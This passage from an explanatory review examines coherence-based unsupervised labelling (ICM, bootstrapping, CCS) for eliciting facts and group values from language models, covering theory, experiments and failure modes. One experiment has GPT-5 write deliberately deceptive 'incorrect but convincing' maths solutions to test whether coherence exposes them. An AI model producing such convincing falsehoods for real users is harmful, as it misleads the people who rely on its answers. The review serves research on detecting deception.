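Nobody knows the true labels in advance, so the paper's main theorem assumes that a random process generates them. The guarantee is best when the prior is as close as possible to that process. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits each label takes when it is encoded using the prior's probabilities instead of the process's. For example, if 80% of a group's answers are conservative and the model predicts 60%, each label takes an average of 0.13 extra bits, or 24 bits over 180 items. A pretrained model has learned from the largest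 sample available, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that it is the best prior a developer can get.

The theorem identifies the prior that maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, but the paper cautions that a method with the best guarantee can still do worse than others on ordinary problems. It also points out that anyone can make a method "optimal" for some lower bound by subtracting a suitable term from a valid one. The paper does not compare the method with other regularisers, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model's answers.

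The theorem also requires the risk δ to be so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. For a 100-bit set, δ must be far below one in 10^30. If log₂(1/δ) is 1,000 and there are 1,000 checked answers, one term of the bound subtracts 1.41 from the accuracy, which leaves no guarantee. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take 200,000 answers. The theorem is a reason to prefer one prior over another, but a developer with a few hundred survey answers can't use it to work out how accurate the labels will be.

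### Without any checked answers

Methods that generate labels without asking anyone have no checked accuracy to maximise. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text takes its place. By the rules of probability,

log P(labels | text) + log P(text) = log P(labels) + log P(text | labels)

because both sides equal the log-probability of the labels and the text together. The text is fixed, so the labels that a pretrained model makes most probable are also the ones that do best on the right-hand side. These labels are simple in themselves, and a model that had learned from them would be good at predicting the text. Predicting the text resembles accuracy on checked answers, and the simplicity of the labels resembles the penalty.

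The two procedures are not exactly alike, but Qiu and colleagues conjecture that they are equivalent if there are roughly as many unlabelled items as similar examples in the pretraining data. Their argument assumes, among other things, that a model's prediction loss is roughly proportional to its number of errors. They state that nothing else in their paper depends on the conjecture. But without something like it, the theorems don't apply to a search that uses coherence alone, as ICM does.

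The difficulty would remain even with a perfect prior. Yoshida and Goyal (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a tiny amount of repetitive noise in the training data can make the most probable text degenerate, even if the model has learned the data without error. The same can happen with labels. Suppose a model has learned perfectly from questionnaires with 180 items. One respondent in 1,000 ticks True for every item to finish quickly, and the rest are spread evenly over a million other answer patterns. Each of those patterns has a probability of about one in a million, while "all True" has a probability of one in a thousand. A search for the most probable set of answers therefore returns "all True", although 99.9% of respondents answered differently. Checking a few answers would expose the mistake.

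Yoshida and Goyal propose searching only among outputs that lack the known flaw. ICM's consistency rule does roughly this for some uniform labellings. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) develops a different theory, in which the improved model is the coherent one closest to the original, much like moving a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent point. This method doesn't search for the model's most probable set of outputs. The paper also shows that one natural worst-case version of the idea can't guarantee an improvement in general.

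### Coherent but false

A conspiracy theory can be coherent, but Qiu and colleagues argue that a search for coherence need not find one, because the search starts from a prior shaped by human text. A set of answers that contradicts this text takes more bits to encode. The true set must take fewer bits than the average set drawn from the prior, even if it doesn't include the model's most likely answer to every question. Qiu and colleagues accept that the search may otherwise settle on something coherent and false, and they leave open whether the prior is enough to single out one best set.

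This condition is harder to meet for values than it sounds. In the earlier survey with two questions, 90% of people give both majority answers. If the model's probabilities match the survey, an average draw takes 0.62 bits. The two majority answers take only 0.15 bits, so they meet the condition. But if a group sides with the majority on one question and the minority on the other, its true labels take 5.3 bits and fail. The prior therefore gives the least protection to groups whose views depart from the usual pattern. A developer can't tell whether the condition holds for a group without asking some of its members.

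The paper's historical example is the defence of slavery, which Qiu and colleagues say became visibly incoherent in light of new ideas such as universal human rights. If they are right, the correction came from the new ideas. A model trained only on the writings of a slaveholding society would probably have needed few bits to describe the defence, because so many of the writers took it for granted.

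### What people write, answer and endorse

For arithmetic, the process that produces text is close to the one that produces true answers, since people mostly write correct sums. For values, there are at least three processes: what people write, what they tell a pollster, and what they would stand by after thinking about it. A pretrained model approximates what people write. The theorem supports using the model for survey labels only if people's writing resembles their survey answers, and for endorsed labels only if it resembles their considered judgements.

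Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) directly compared models' answers with people's survey answers in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They had three base models and their chat versions answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey as interview participants, first with no group specified and then as members of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. The base models came closer to the human answers than the chat models did in every comparison. But about a quarter of a base model's answers would have to change to match the human distribution, and the base models were closer to that distribution than an even spread over the four options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, they were closer in 20 of 21.

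The base models also got the pattern of differences between groups roughly right, but they predicted differences about 70% as large as the real ones, while the chat models predicted differences twice as large. These models were fairly small, and the survey dates from 2019, before much of their training text was written. A model can get the spread of answers wrong and still pick the right majority label, so the result is only indirect evidence about the labels in Mahbub and colleagues' experiments.

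It isn't clear which of a model's outputs represents its knowledge of a group. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three chat models to answer the World Values Survey as typical members of various countries. They recorded the probability of each option and, separately, the percentages each model gave when asked to estimate them. The two measures gave different top answers on 37% of questions, and neither was consistently closer to the most common human answer.

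The option probabilities were also far too concentrated. Their average entropy, a measure of spread, was between 0.17 and 0.51, compared with 0.77 for the human answers. This distorts description lengths. An answer that 40% of people give should take 1.3 bits, but it takes 4.3 bits if the model assigns it a probability of 5%. A search with such a prior would penalise common minority views as if they were rare. The study covered only chat models, and base models may have less of this problem.

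Neither experiment measured endorsement, and it is hard to see how more text would show what people endorse. People write to persuade, joke and condemn, and those who write most about a group's values may not be typical members. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a different prior for value alignment, a model already trained on human feedback to behave well. Under this prior, deceptive behaviour would take many bits to describe. This could spread good values from one context to others, but the values would come from the people who gave the feedback, and coherence would only make the model apply them more uniformly.

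### Experiments with mathematics and research questions

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and most of them concern questions with right answers. In one, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deceptive ones, meant to be "incorrect but convincing", to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. The model misjudged single deceptive solutions, but as a group the honest solutions scored higher on Shogenji's ratio because they made one another more probable.

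Qiu and colleagues explain that a deceptive solution has to leave out true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems. This is good evidence that coherence can carry information that a weak judge misses in single answers. It doesn't show that joint log-probability, the quantity in the theorems, would have favoured honesty, because that quantity also includes the individual scores. A wrong label that follows a stereotype may also differ from a false proof, because it can fit the surrounding labels very well.

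Another experiment used coherence to improve answers. A small chat model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, answered 100 school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each of 40 rounds, a random quarter of the problems went into the prompt with their current answers, and the model answered the other three quarters again. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The paper also reports a "peak" of 45.9%, but this is the average of each run's best round, which nobody could identify without the answer key.

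In a rerun, the improvement carried over to 200 questions outside the search, where accuracy rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with a different way of prompting, so the search probably recovered ability that the model already had. This is what the theory would predict and all that ICM is supposed to do.

Qiu and colleagues compared priors by using base, chat and reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models to measure the coherence of eight models' answers to open-ended research questions. They checked whether the models with more coherent answers had higher ratings on LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers. With small priors, the three versions predicted the ratings about equally well. As the priors grew, the base versions improved relative to the others and the chat versions did worst. This agrees with the theory,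 which implies that pretrained priors are better, although eight models are very few and LMArena ratings measure what users like as well as what is true. The result is also weak evidence against using a chat model as the prior for values.

### Too much optimisation

Optimizing answers for coherence for too long can make them worse. Qiu and colleagues sometimes saw text become unnatural to human readers after many rounds, even though it still scored well on automatic tests. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time given the other answers. After 2,048 rounds, it was answering the scientific questions in the emotional style and described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues describe this example as lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results. Still, if a persona includes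 two groups with different values, a similar search might well produce only one group's labels.

Qiu and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in theory. First, the prior may differ slightly from what the developer wants. This does little harm to accuracy, because the description length of the truth changes only slightly, but it can do arbitrarily large harm to alignment if the desired values exist only as a tendency in the prior. Second, unlabelled items on a narrow topic may outnumber the relevant training examples, as might happen with a long questionnaire about a country that has little text online. Accuracy can then fall without limit. Qiu and colleagues say that this excess of items does not harm alignment, but that assumes the prior already contains the right values.

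Related training experiments show the same rise and fall. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to the same mathematics problem. At first it improved as much as a model trained with the correct answers. Then, under nearly all the settings they tried, its accuracy fell while the agreement among its answers kept rising. They also used a closely related reward, for the model's confidence, on 25 problems one at a time. The model's main answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

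The number of problems also mattered. Training was stable on 128 or fewer and collapsed on 512 or more. This fits the warning about too many items, but Ding (2026) explains it differently in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Any parameter that pushes all the answers in the same direction receives a signal from every problem, while parameters specific to one problem receive only that problem's share. With enough problems, the common push outweighs the problem-specific ones, and the model gives the same answer to everything. In a small network, removing the parameter that produced the common push prevented the collapse.

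In the simplest version of Ding's model, the common push grows only while the model being trained is undecided, giving each of two answers a probability between 0.21 and 0.79. One would expect a model to be undecided on contested value questions. These results concern training, whereas ICM in its basic form leaves the model unchanged, so they apply most directly to methods that train a model on its own labels.

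As remedies, Qiu and colleagues propose stopping the search early, using fewer items, or raising the temperature so that the search is less strict about choosing the most probable labels. To find the right setting, the developer has to notice when the answers start getting worse. The coherence score may still be rising at that point, so the developer needs another check. For mathematics they can use an answer key, but for values they would have to go back to the people whose values the labels are meant to express.

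## Experiments that steer models with coherent value examples

Researchers who test a method such as ICM usually have people's answers already. They hide these answers from the search, let it produce its own labels, and compare a model trained on those labels with one trained on people's answers. Wen and colleagues (2025) and Mahbub and colleagues (2026) reported that the two kinds of label work about equally well. A third team examined ICM's components and found that methods that need much less computation perform almost as well. It also found that a leak of correct answers may have inflated one of ICM's best scores.

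### ICM against gold and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues ran ICM on three main tasks, of which only the last is about values: spotting misconceptions in TruthfulQA, checking solutions to GSM8K's maths problems, and choosing the better of two replies in Alpaca.

ICM labelled between 2,000 and 2,600 training items for each task. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) a Llama 3.1 base model on these labels and scored it on new items. They did the same with labels from people and from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model.

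| Source of the training labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| People (gold labels for the first two tasks) | 92.0% | 78.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |

On the two factual tasks, ICM's labels did about a point worse than gold labels. On Alpaca, they did 2.5 points better than the human labels, a difference of about 23 of the 933 test pairs.

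This result doesn't mean that ICM identifies people's preferences better than people do. Each training pair in Alpaca has a label from a single annotator, while the gold label on a test pair is the majority vote of four. One annotator's labels contain mistakes and personal quirks that a vote partly averages out. ICM's labels don't reflect any one annotator's quirks, so they may predict the vote better. People's judgments are still the standard, and the model trained on ICM's labels disagreed with the majority vote on almost a third of the test pairs.

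Wen and colleagues also tried a task on which a model can be more accurate than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify the man's. ICM's labels led to 79.7% accuracy, while five human annotators reached about 60%. But a blogger's sex is a fact that doesn't depend on the annotators, and no such fact settles which reply people prefer.

To test whether models tolerate a few wrong labels, Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate sets whose errors were placed at random. ICM's labels always did substantially better as examples in a prompt. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. That explanation would hold just as well if the model's understanding were mistaken.

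### From labels to an assistant

In the most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant, and the result changed between versions of their paper. In the first version, from June 2025, they used ICM to label 6,000 pairs of replies from the data behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a reward model on these pairs, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, and trained a final reward model on the resulting labels. The final model was right 75.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for a model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

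They then used reinforcement learning to train two assistants, each to score highly on one of the two reward models. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of their head-to-head comparisons. Both did much worse than Anthropic's released Haiku model, which had much more training and beat the human-label assistant 92% of the time.

The revised version of the paper uses a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and makes a weaker claim. The two assistants score about the same on average, with ICM's doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The reward model trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs did better than one trained on 512 human labels, but worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels had led to slightly better results than 5,000 human labels. The stronger model evidently had more to learn from human labels,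 at least on the harder parts of the test.

In both versions, another Anthropic reward model judged the assistants' replies, so a high score doesn't show that users would endorse the replies. People still chose the values when they described the task. Wen and colleagues write that the method gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

### Simpler methods and a failed rerun

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of ICM do the work, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They left out the search for mutual predictability and tested some of the remaining parts alone and in combination:

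- Random examples. The prompt contains a few cases with random labels, which at least show the model what the task looks like.
- Bootstrapping. The model labels some cases without any examples, then sees its own labels as examples when it labels more cases, and so on for another round.
- Consistency. Of two opposing claims, the one the model finds more probable gets True and the other gets False.

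Random examples alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many gold examples. Bootstrapping combined with consistency closed 83% to 100% of that gap. With fine-tuning instead of prompting, the combination closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

The Alpaca results matter most for values, and they make ICM's success there look less impressive. A single example with a random label brought the model to within a percentage point of its accuracy with gold examples. Apparently the model could already predict which replies people tend to prefer, and the example only showed it the format of the question. If so, any reasonable set of labels would match gold labels in a prompt, so a match is poor evidence that the labels are good. In fine-tuning, labels that the model produced without any examples worked almost as well as human labels once the team had made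 them consistent.

The prompts in the original experiments also ended with a stray space. Llama models tend to produce a number after a space, so if "The capital of France is" ends with one, the model continues with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space raised accuracy slightly in prompts without examples and more in prompts with random ones. The low baseline accuracies that ICM improved on were therefore partly due to formatting.

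The TruthfulQA experiment has a more serious problem. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency rule actually used relied on the gold labels, rather than simply forbidding two different answers from both being True. The search had to give the same label to answers with the same gold label, and opposite labels to answers with opposite gold labels. It therefore had information about which answers belonged together, though not about which group was true.

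One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label, so a model that can confidently reject London can label all four correctly, even if it can't judge Saint Petersburg. The answers also contradict one another, which makes "all False" look more likely than "all True" even without information about any of the cities. It isn't clear how much these two effects contribute to the 90.9%. Alpaca's rule uses no gold labels, so this label leak doesn't affect it.

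On Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues struggled to get ICM to work at all, even though they ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed were right. Label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than chance, before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar difficulties.

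Shrivastava and colleagues could detect the collapse only because they had the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, call this kind of failure silent because it may go unnoticed until the system does something badly wrong.

ICM also takes a lot of computation. Each step has to predict every label collected so far, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

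With about 30,000 training items instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about ten points, but the simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of human labels teaches the model something new, while a model's own labels can only bring out what it has already learned. They didn't test ICM with this many items.

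Coherence may still be useful, because in bootstrapping the model chooses each label after reading others, so the labels come to fit one another even though nobody computes a score. But these results do suggest that the score and the long search add little. In the online discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper, a commenter who mentored the follow-up became "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another, who was replicating the work, thought that consistency mattered much more, along with words such as "truthfulness" in the task description.

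### Thirteen countries, three parties and four tastes

Alpaca treats helpfulness as one thing that everybody agrees on. Mahbub and colleagues asked whether ICM can also produce labels for groups that disagree, and they used four data sets:

| Data set | Personas | What each claim says |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries, from Brazil to Turkey | Most people in the country would give this survey answer |
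| OpinionQA | Democrats, Republicans and independents | Most of the group would give this survey answer |
| Persona-Tailoring | Four tastes in conversation | Someone with this taste would prefer this reply |
| OvertonBench | Democrats, Republicans and independents | Most of the group would give this free-text answer |

The survey data include only questions with two or three possible answers, because merging the answers on a five-point scale or tracking all five separately made the data lopsided. The gold label depends on the most common answer in the group, which can produce sets of conflicting answers, as the section on inconsistent values in people and in groups explains.

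The experiments split each persona's questions into four parts. After the base model labelled the claims, its chat version was tested on each part in turn, with labelled claims from the other three parts in its prompt. The main experiments used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A single ICM search took four to six hours.

On GlobalOpinionQA, the chat model got the following share of answers right, averaged over the four parts:

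| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9% |
| Random labels | 61.4% |
| As many correct labels as ICM's, but less coherent | 67.0% |
| Gold labels | 70.9% |
| ICM's labels | 71.7% |

(The paper's main text has 71.2% for gold labels.) On OpinionQA, the model scored 69.5% without examples, 81.0% with gold labels and 81.9% with ICM's labels. In both cases the difference between the two sets of labels is too small to mean much. On GlobalOpinionQA, the model scored higher with ICM's labels than with gold labels in three of the four parts, by at most 2.6 points, and 2.2 points lower in the fourth.

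Random labels made the model do worse than no labels at all, so the choice of labels matters on these questions, unlike on Alpaca. This makes the match with gold labels more informative here. But gold labels added only seven points on GlobalOpinionQA. Knowing what most Brazilians think about a hundred or so questions evidently doesn't help the model much in predicting their answer to the next one, so ICM had a smaller gain to match.

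For conversational tastes, the gains over an empty prompt ranged from 2.5 points for people who like step-by-step instructions to almost 12 for people who like an empathetic coach. In OvertonBench, the model wrote free-form answers, which were scored out of 5 for how well they represented the group. ICM's examples barely changed the score for Democrats (from 4.75 to 4.80), whom the model already represented well, but raised it from 3.82 to 4.18 for independents and from 2.80 to 3.88 for Republicans. These results fit the concern that chat models lean liberal, and they show that a prompt can partly reduce that lean.

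Mahbub and colleagues repeated the comparisons with five other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The weakest, OLMo-3-7B, did no better with ICM's examples than without any on GlobalOpinionQA and OvertonBench. A search can only elicit what a model has already learned about a group. On conversational tastes, though, the smaller model in each family gained more than the larger one, perhaps because even small models have learned what a concise reply looks like.

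### Wrong labels that steer well

ICM's labels steered models as well as gold labels did, even though many of them were wrong. Across the 13 countries, an average of 81% were correct, ranging from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. In OpinionQA, about 90% were correct for Republicans and Democrats, but only 76% for independents. The lower accuracy for independents is roughly what one would expect if the search relies on a group's views forming a recognisable pattern, since their views form less of one.

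The accuracy of the labels poorly predicted how well they steered the model. Only 58% of the labels for people who like a scholarly, nuanced conversation were correct, yet they raised accuracy on new questions from 66% to 70%. The Republican labels in OvertonBench were 62.5% correct and produced the largest gain of the three groups. The three countries where the steered model did worst included Britain, whose labels were more accurate than average at 83.5%, but not Pakistan, whose labels were the least accurate.

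Mahbub and colleagues think that partly wrong labels can steer a model well because they are coherent. Their main evidence is the third row of the table above, where the control labels are exactly as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, as in Wen and colleagues' test with random errors. If only accuracy mattered, the two sets would steer the model equally well.

ICM's labels did better, but the size of the advantage is not quite clear. The paper's text reports about eight points on GlobalOpinionQA, while its breakdown shows 4.7 points (71.7% against 67.0%). The eight-point figure may come from the wrong comparison, since it is close to the gap between ICM's labels and no examples at all (71.7% against 63.9%).

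The advantage also varied across the four parts of the data, where it was 4.2, 8.5, 0.0 and 6.2 points. A standard t-test on these four numbers gives a p-value of about 0.08, so this result would not be convincing alone. The other models and data sets provide much stronger evidence. ICM's labels beat the control in 23 of 24 combinations of model and data set, and in the one exception every method was near chance. The 24 results aren't independent, because the same questions recur across models, but it would be hard to attribute them all to luck.

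### What the control can support

The control supports only a claim about steering, not one about correctness or endorsement. The experimenters deliberately made the two sets equally correct, so the control can't show that coherent labels are more often correct. Testing that would require sets that differ in coherence and are free to differ in accuracy.

Some of the other results bear on correctness, though not decisively. The base model gets 54% on GlobalOpinionQA when it answers without examples, while ICM's labels, which come from the same model, are about 81% correct. Something in ICM's procedure clearly helps, but Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments raise the question of how much of the improvement comes from merely showing the model some examples, or from letting it reuse its own predictions. The comparison can't answer this because it doesn't include bootstrapping.

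A less favorable explanation could also account for why coherent labels steer well. Suppose a group gives the answer its general outlook would suggest on 80 of 100 questions and departs from it on the other 20. Gold labels record all 20 exceptions. A coherent set might follow the outlook on every question, which would make 20 labels wrong. A control set might also have 20 errors, but scattered at random, so that about 16 fall on typical questions and 4 on exceptional ones.

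| Set of 100 labels | Correct | Follow the group's general outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100 | 80 |
| Coherent | 80 | 100 |
| Random errors | 80 | 68 |

The coherent set shows the group's outlook more clearly than any other set, including the gold set. A model that learns this outlook will answer about 80% of new questions correctly. The outlook is harder to learn from the control set, which contains 32 counterexamples to it. The coherent labels therefore work better for training than equally accurate labels, and may work as well as gold labels, because their errors all make the group look more uniform than it is.

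This is only a hypothesis, but it fits another finding. On GlobalOpinionQA, ICM's labels beat gold labels when the prompt held just 20 or 30 examples, few enough that a handful of exceptions would most obscure a pattern. If the hypothesis is right, a model steered by ICM's labels should do worst on questions where a group's answers surprise people. An average over all questions would not show this, and members of the group might mind those mistakes the most.

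Another possibility is that the labels suit the particular model. In every test, the base model that produced the labels and the chat model that used them came from the same family, such as Llama or Qwen. The chat model may learn the base model's errors easily because it would have made many of them too. Steering Qwen with Llama's labels would test this. If the advantage over the control shrank, part of the effect attributed to coherence would have come from the similarity between the two models.

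Mahbub and colleagues conclude more than the control supports. Drawing on reflective equilibrium, they conclude that the validity of a set of value examples depends more on its overall consistency than on the correctness of each label. But reflective equilibrium describes how a person reaches judgements they can stand by. In this experiment no person adjusted anything, and the score measured agreement with survey majorities.

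One of the paper's smaller tests shows that a model can be highly consistent and still often wrong. Models judged each option of two-option survey questions separately, and the test measured how often they labeled exactly one option True. Models with ICM's examples did this more often than models with gold examples. But on GlobalOpinionQA, the base model without any examples was also highly consistent, and it was wrong nearly half the time.

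ICM's examples also brought the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. The average gap was about 20 percentage points without examples, 15 to 17 with ICM's examples, and 15 to 16 with gold examples. With gaps this large, a developer still couldn't rely on the model's confidence in its answers about a group.

### Four answers from each country

In their last experiment, Mahbub and colleagues added a few human answers for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries where the model did worst with ICM's labels. In each part of the data, they found the question whose label was hardest to predict from the others, replaced that label with the gold one, and ran the search again with the replacement fixed. This took four human labels per country, all of which were already in the survey, so they didn't have to question anyone new.

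Accuracy on new questions rose in all three countries, by more than thirty points in Nigeria, while coherence fell. Some fall was to be expected, because a search that has to keep certain labels has fewer sets to choose from, so its best score can't be higher than an unrestricted search's (assuming that both find the best set available to them). But the score could have stayed the same if people's answers had agreed with the labels the model had already chosen. In Nigeria, then, the set the model scored as most coherent predicted Nigerians' answers less accurately than a set it scored as less coherent, and the coherence scores alone couldn't have shown this.

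A second comparison seems to point the other way. Mahbub and colleagues also tried choosing the four questions at random, and choosing those on which the chat model was least confident when it answered from examples, a standard technique called active learning. Each method used the same number of human labels. (The coherence scores are on the paper's own scale, where higher means more coherent.)

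| Country and method | Accuracy on new questions | Correct labels | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, hardest to predict | 76% | 90% | 125 |
| Britain, active learning | 72% | 83% | 112 |
| Britain, random | 61% | 77% | 102 |
| Indonesia, hardest to predict | 61% | 75% | 150 |
| Indonesia, active learning | 54% | 72% | 149 |
| Indonesia, random | 54% | 81% | 138 |
| Nigeria, hardest to predict | 70% | 92% | 142 |
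| Nigeria, active learning | 37% | 61% | 108 |
| Nigeria, random | 42% | 79% | 99 |

In every country, the method that produced the most coherent labels also led to the most accurate answers on new questions. That method also produced the most correct labels in Britain and Nigeria, but in Indonesia the least coherent set had the most correct labels.

The two comparisons are compatible. Human answers add information that the model lacked, which can make the labels more accurate but less coherent. Once every set contains four human answers, a higher coherence score may mean that the other labels fit those answers well. If so, coherence is a better guide to accuracy when comparing sets that all contain some human answers than when comparing one of them with a set the model generated alone. This is only a suggestion, since it rests on three countries and three methods.

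The results are also less reliable than they look, because all the searches in this experiment used a single random seed and ICM's results can change a lot from one run to the next. In the main experiment, which used no human labels, 82% of Indonesia's labels were correct. With four human labels on the hardest questions, only 75% were. Human answers can hardly have made the labels that much worse, so the difference probably comes from variation between runs. Under random selection, 79% of Nigeria's labels were right, but the model got only 42% of the new questions right, which is hard to explain.

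Nigeria's starting accuracy is also uncertain. The paper describes it as roughly even before the human labels, which suggests about 50%. But the table gives 70% afterwards, and a 33-point rise to 70% would have to start from 37%.

Because the researchers picked the three worst countries, some of them will have done badly partly through bad luck and would tend to improve on a second run whatever the researchers did. The comparison with random selection partly answers this objection, since those searches were also second runs and Nigeria still did badly in them. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the poor results to groups that are scarce in the training text. That is plausible for Nigeria and Indonesia but less so for Britain, which is probably among the countries that English-language training text covers most. For the other ten countries, adding human labels made no statistically significant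 difference.

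## Coherent examples that follow the wrong concept

Someone could label a hundred pairs of replies, each pair answering the same request, by which reply is more accurate, shorter, politer or sounds more left-wing. Under each of these rules, the labels are coherent because they don't contradict each other and anyone who spotted the rule could predict each label from the others. A search for coherence therefore has to select one of the four, and in practice it tends to select the most salient rule, the one the model picks out most readily. If people's preferences follow a different rule, the labels will be systematically wrong, and the coherence score won't reveal the error.

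A set of value examples can be coherent even though its labels follow the wrong concept. This differs from swapping True and False throughout a set, which also leaves it coherent, but with labels that follow the right concept in reverse.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed a task that ICM could not do. They imagined a user who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the team kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", which was always the preferred poem. The task description mentioned only judging which poem is better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than random guessing.

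The user's real preferences are extremely coherent, even though nobody could have guessed them from the description. If 99 pairs in the prompt follow the sun rule and the model has learned the pattern, it can almost certainly predict the label for the last pair. Labels based on general poetic quality are harder to predict from one another because that standard is vaguer. The correct labels could therefore easily score higher on mutual predictability than the ones ICM finds.

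Labels that always favour the longer poem, or the one with fewer commas, could also be coherent. The search never compares all these possibilities. It starts from a few random labels and adds ones the model rates as likely, which presumably leads it towards whatever the model already associates with a good poem.

The sun rule is unrelated to ordinary poetic quality, so accuracy fell to chance. A wrong concept that overlaps with the right one would be harder to detect. If labels for "sounds kind" agree with labels for "is kind" on 85% of cases, accuracy on a random sample will look acceptable, but all the errors will be about people who are kind without sounding kind or who sound kind without being so.

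### Why consistency can't identify the truth

Researchers ran into this problem before ICM existed. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS is a method for finding knowledge represented in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text.

CCS turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier called a probe reads the activations for each text and gives a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Nobody tells the probe any correct answers. Training adjusts it to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

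- Consistency: (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²
- Confidence: (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence penalty keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this kind of consistency and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any feature with two values fits the structure perfectly. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Its penalties are:

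- Consistency: (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0
- Confidence: one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the smaller is 0, and its square is 0

Squares are never negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's overall answer to a question is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is h. For 180 questions there are 2^180 such rules, all with a perfect score, and only one gives every question its true answer.

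A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues added a second theorem, which covers any probe and any chosen set of answers. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the chosen answer, each of its two numbers is replaced with 1 minus that number. If the probe gives 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01. After the replacement, the numbers are 0.1 and 0.8, and the penalty is (0.1 − 0.2)², also 0.01. The confidence penalty stays at 0.01 too, provided it treats numbers near 1 the same as numbers near 0. (The original version didn't, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it because they saw no reason for the asymmetry.) So for any set of answers, every probe has a counterpart that gives those answers and has the same total penalty.

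Neither theorem shows that training will produce an arbitrary probe, or that a simple probe can represent every rule. The probe that training produces depends on factors such as the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and no argument guarantees that these favour a probe that tracks the truth.

Only the proof's point about contradictions carries over to ICM. If a set contains 50 mirror-image pairs, 2^50 labellings have no contradictions. But ICM also uses mutual predictability, which rewards patterns that run across questions. CCS can't do this because it penalises each question separately. Random labels score badly on mutual predictability, which narrows the 2^50 down to labellings whose pattern the model can recognise. These are far fewer, but they still include the ones based on length, politeness and political leaning.

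### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then checked which features the methods find in practice. They tested CCS and two standard techniques for finding patterns in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering. The main task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

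The methods did well on ordinary prompts. The team then added a random word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means sorted the reviews mostly by the random word, and a substantial share of the CCS runs sorted them perfectly by that word.

No real dataset looks like that, so the next test was more realistic. The prompt described an expert called Alice, whom everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

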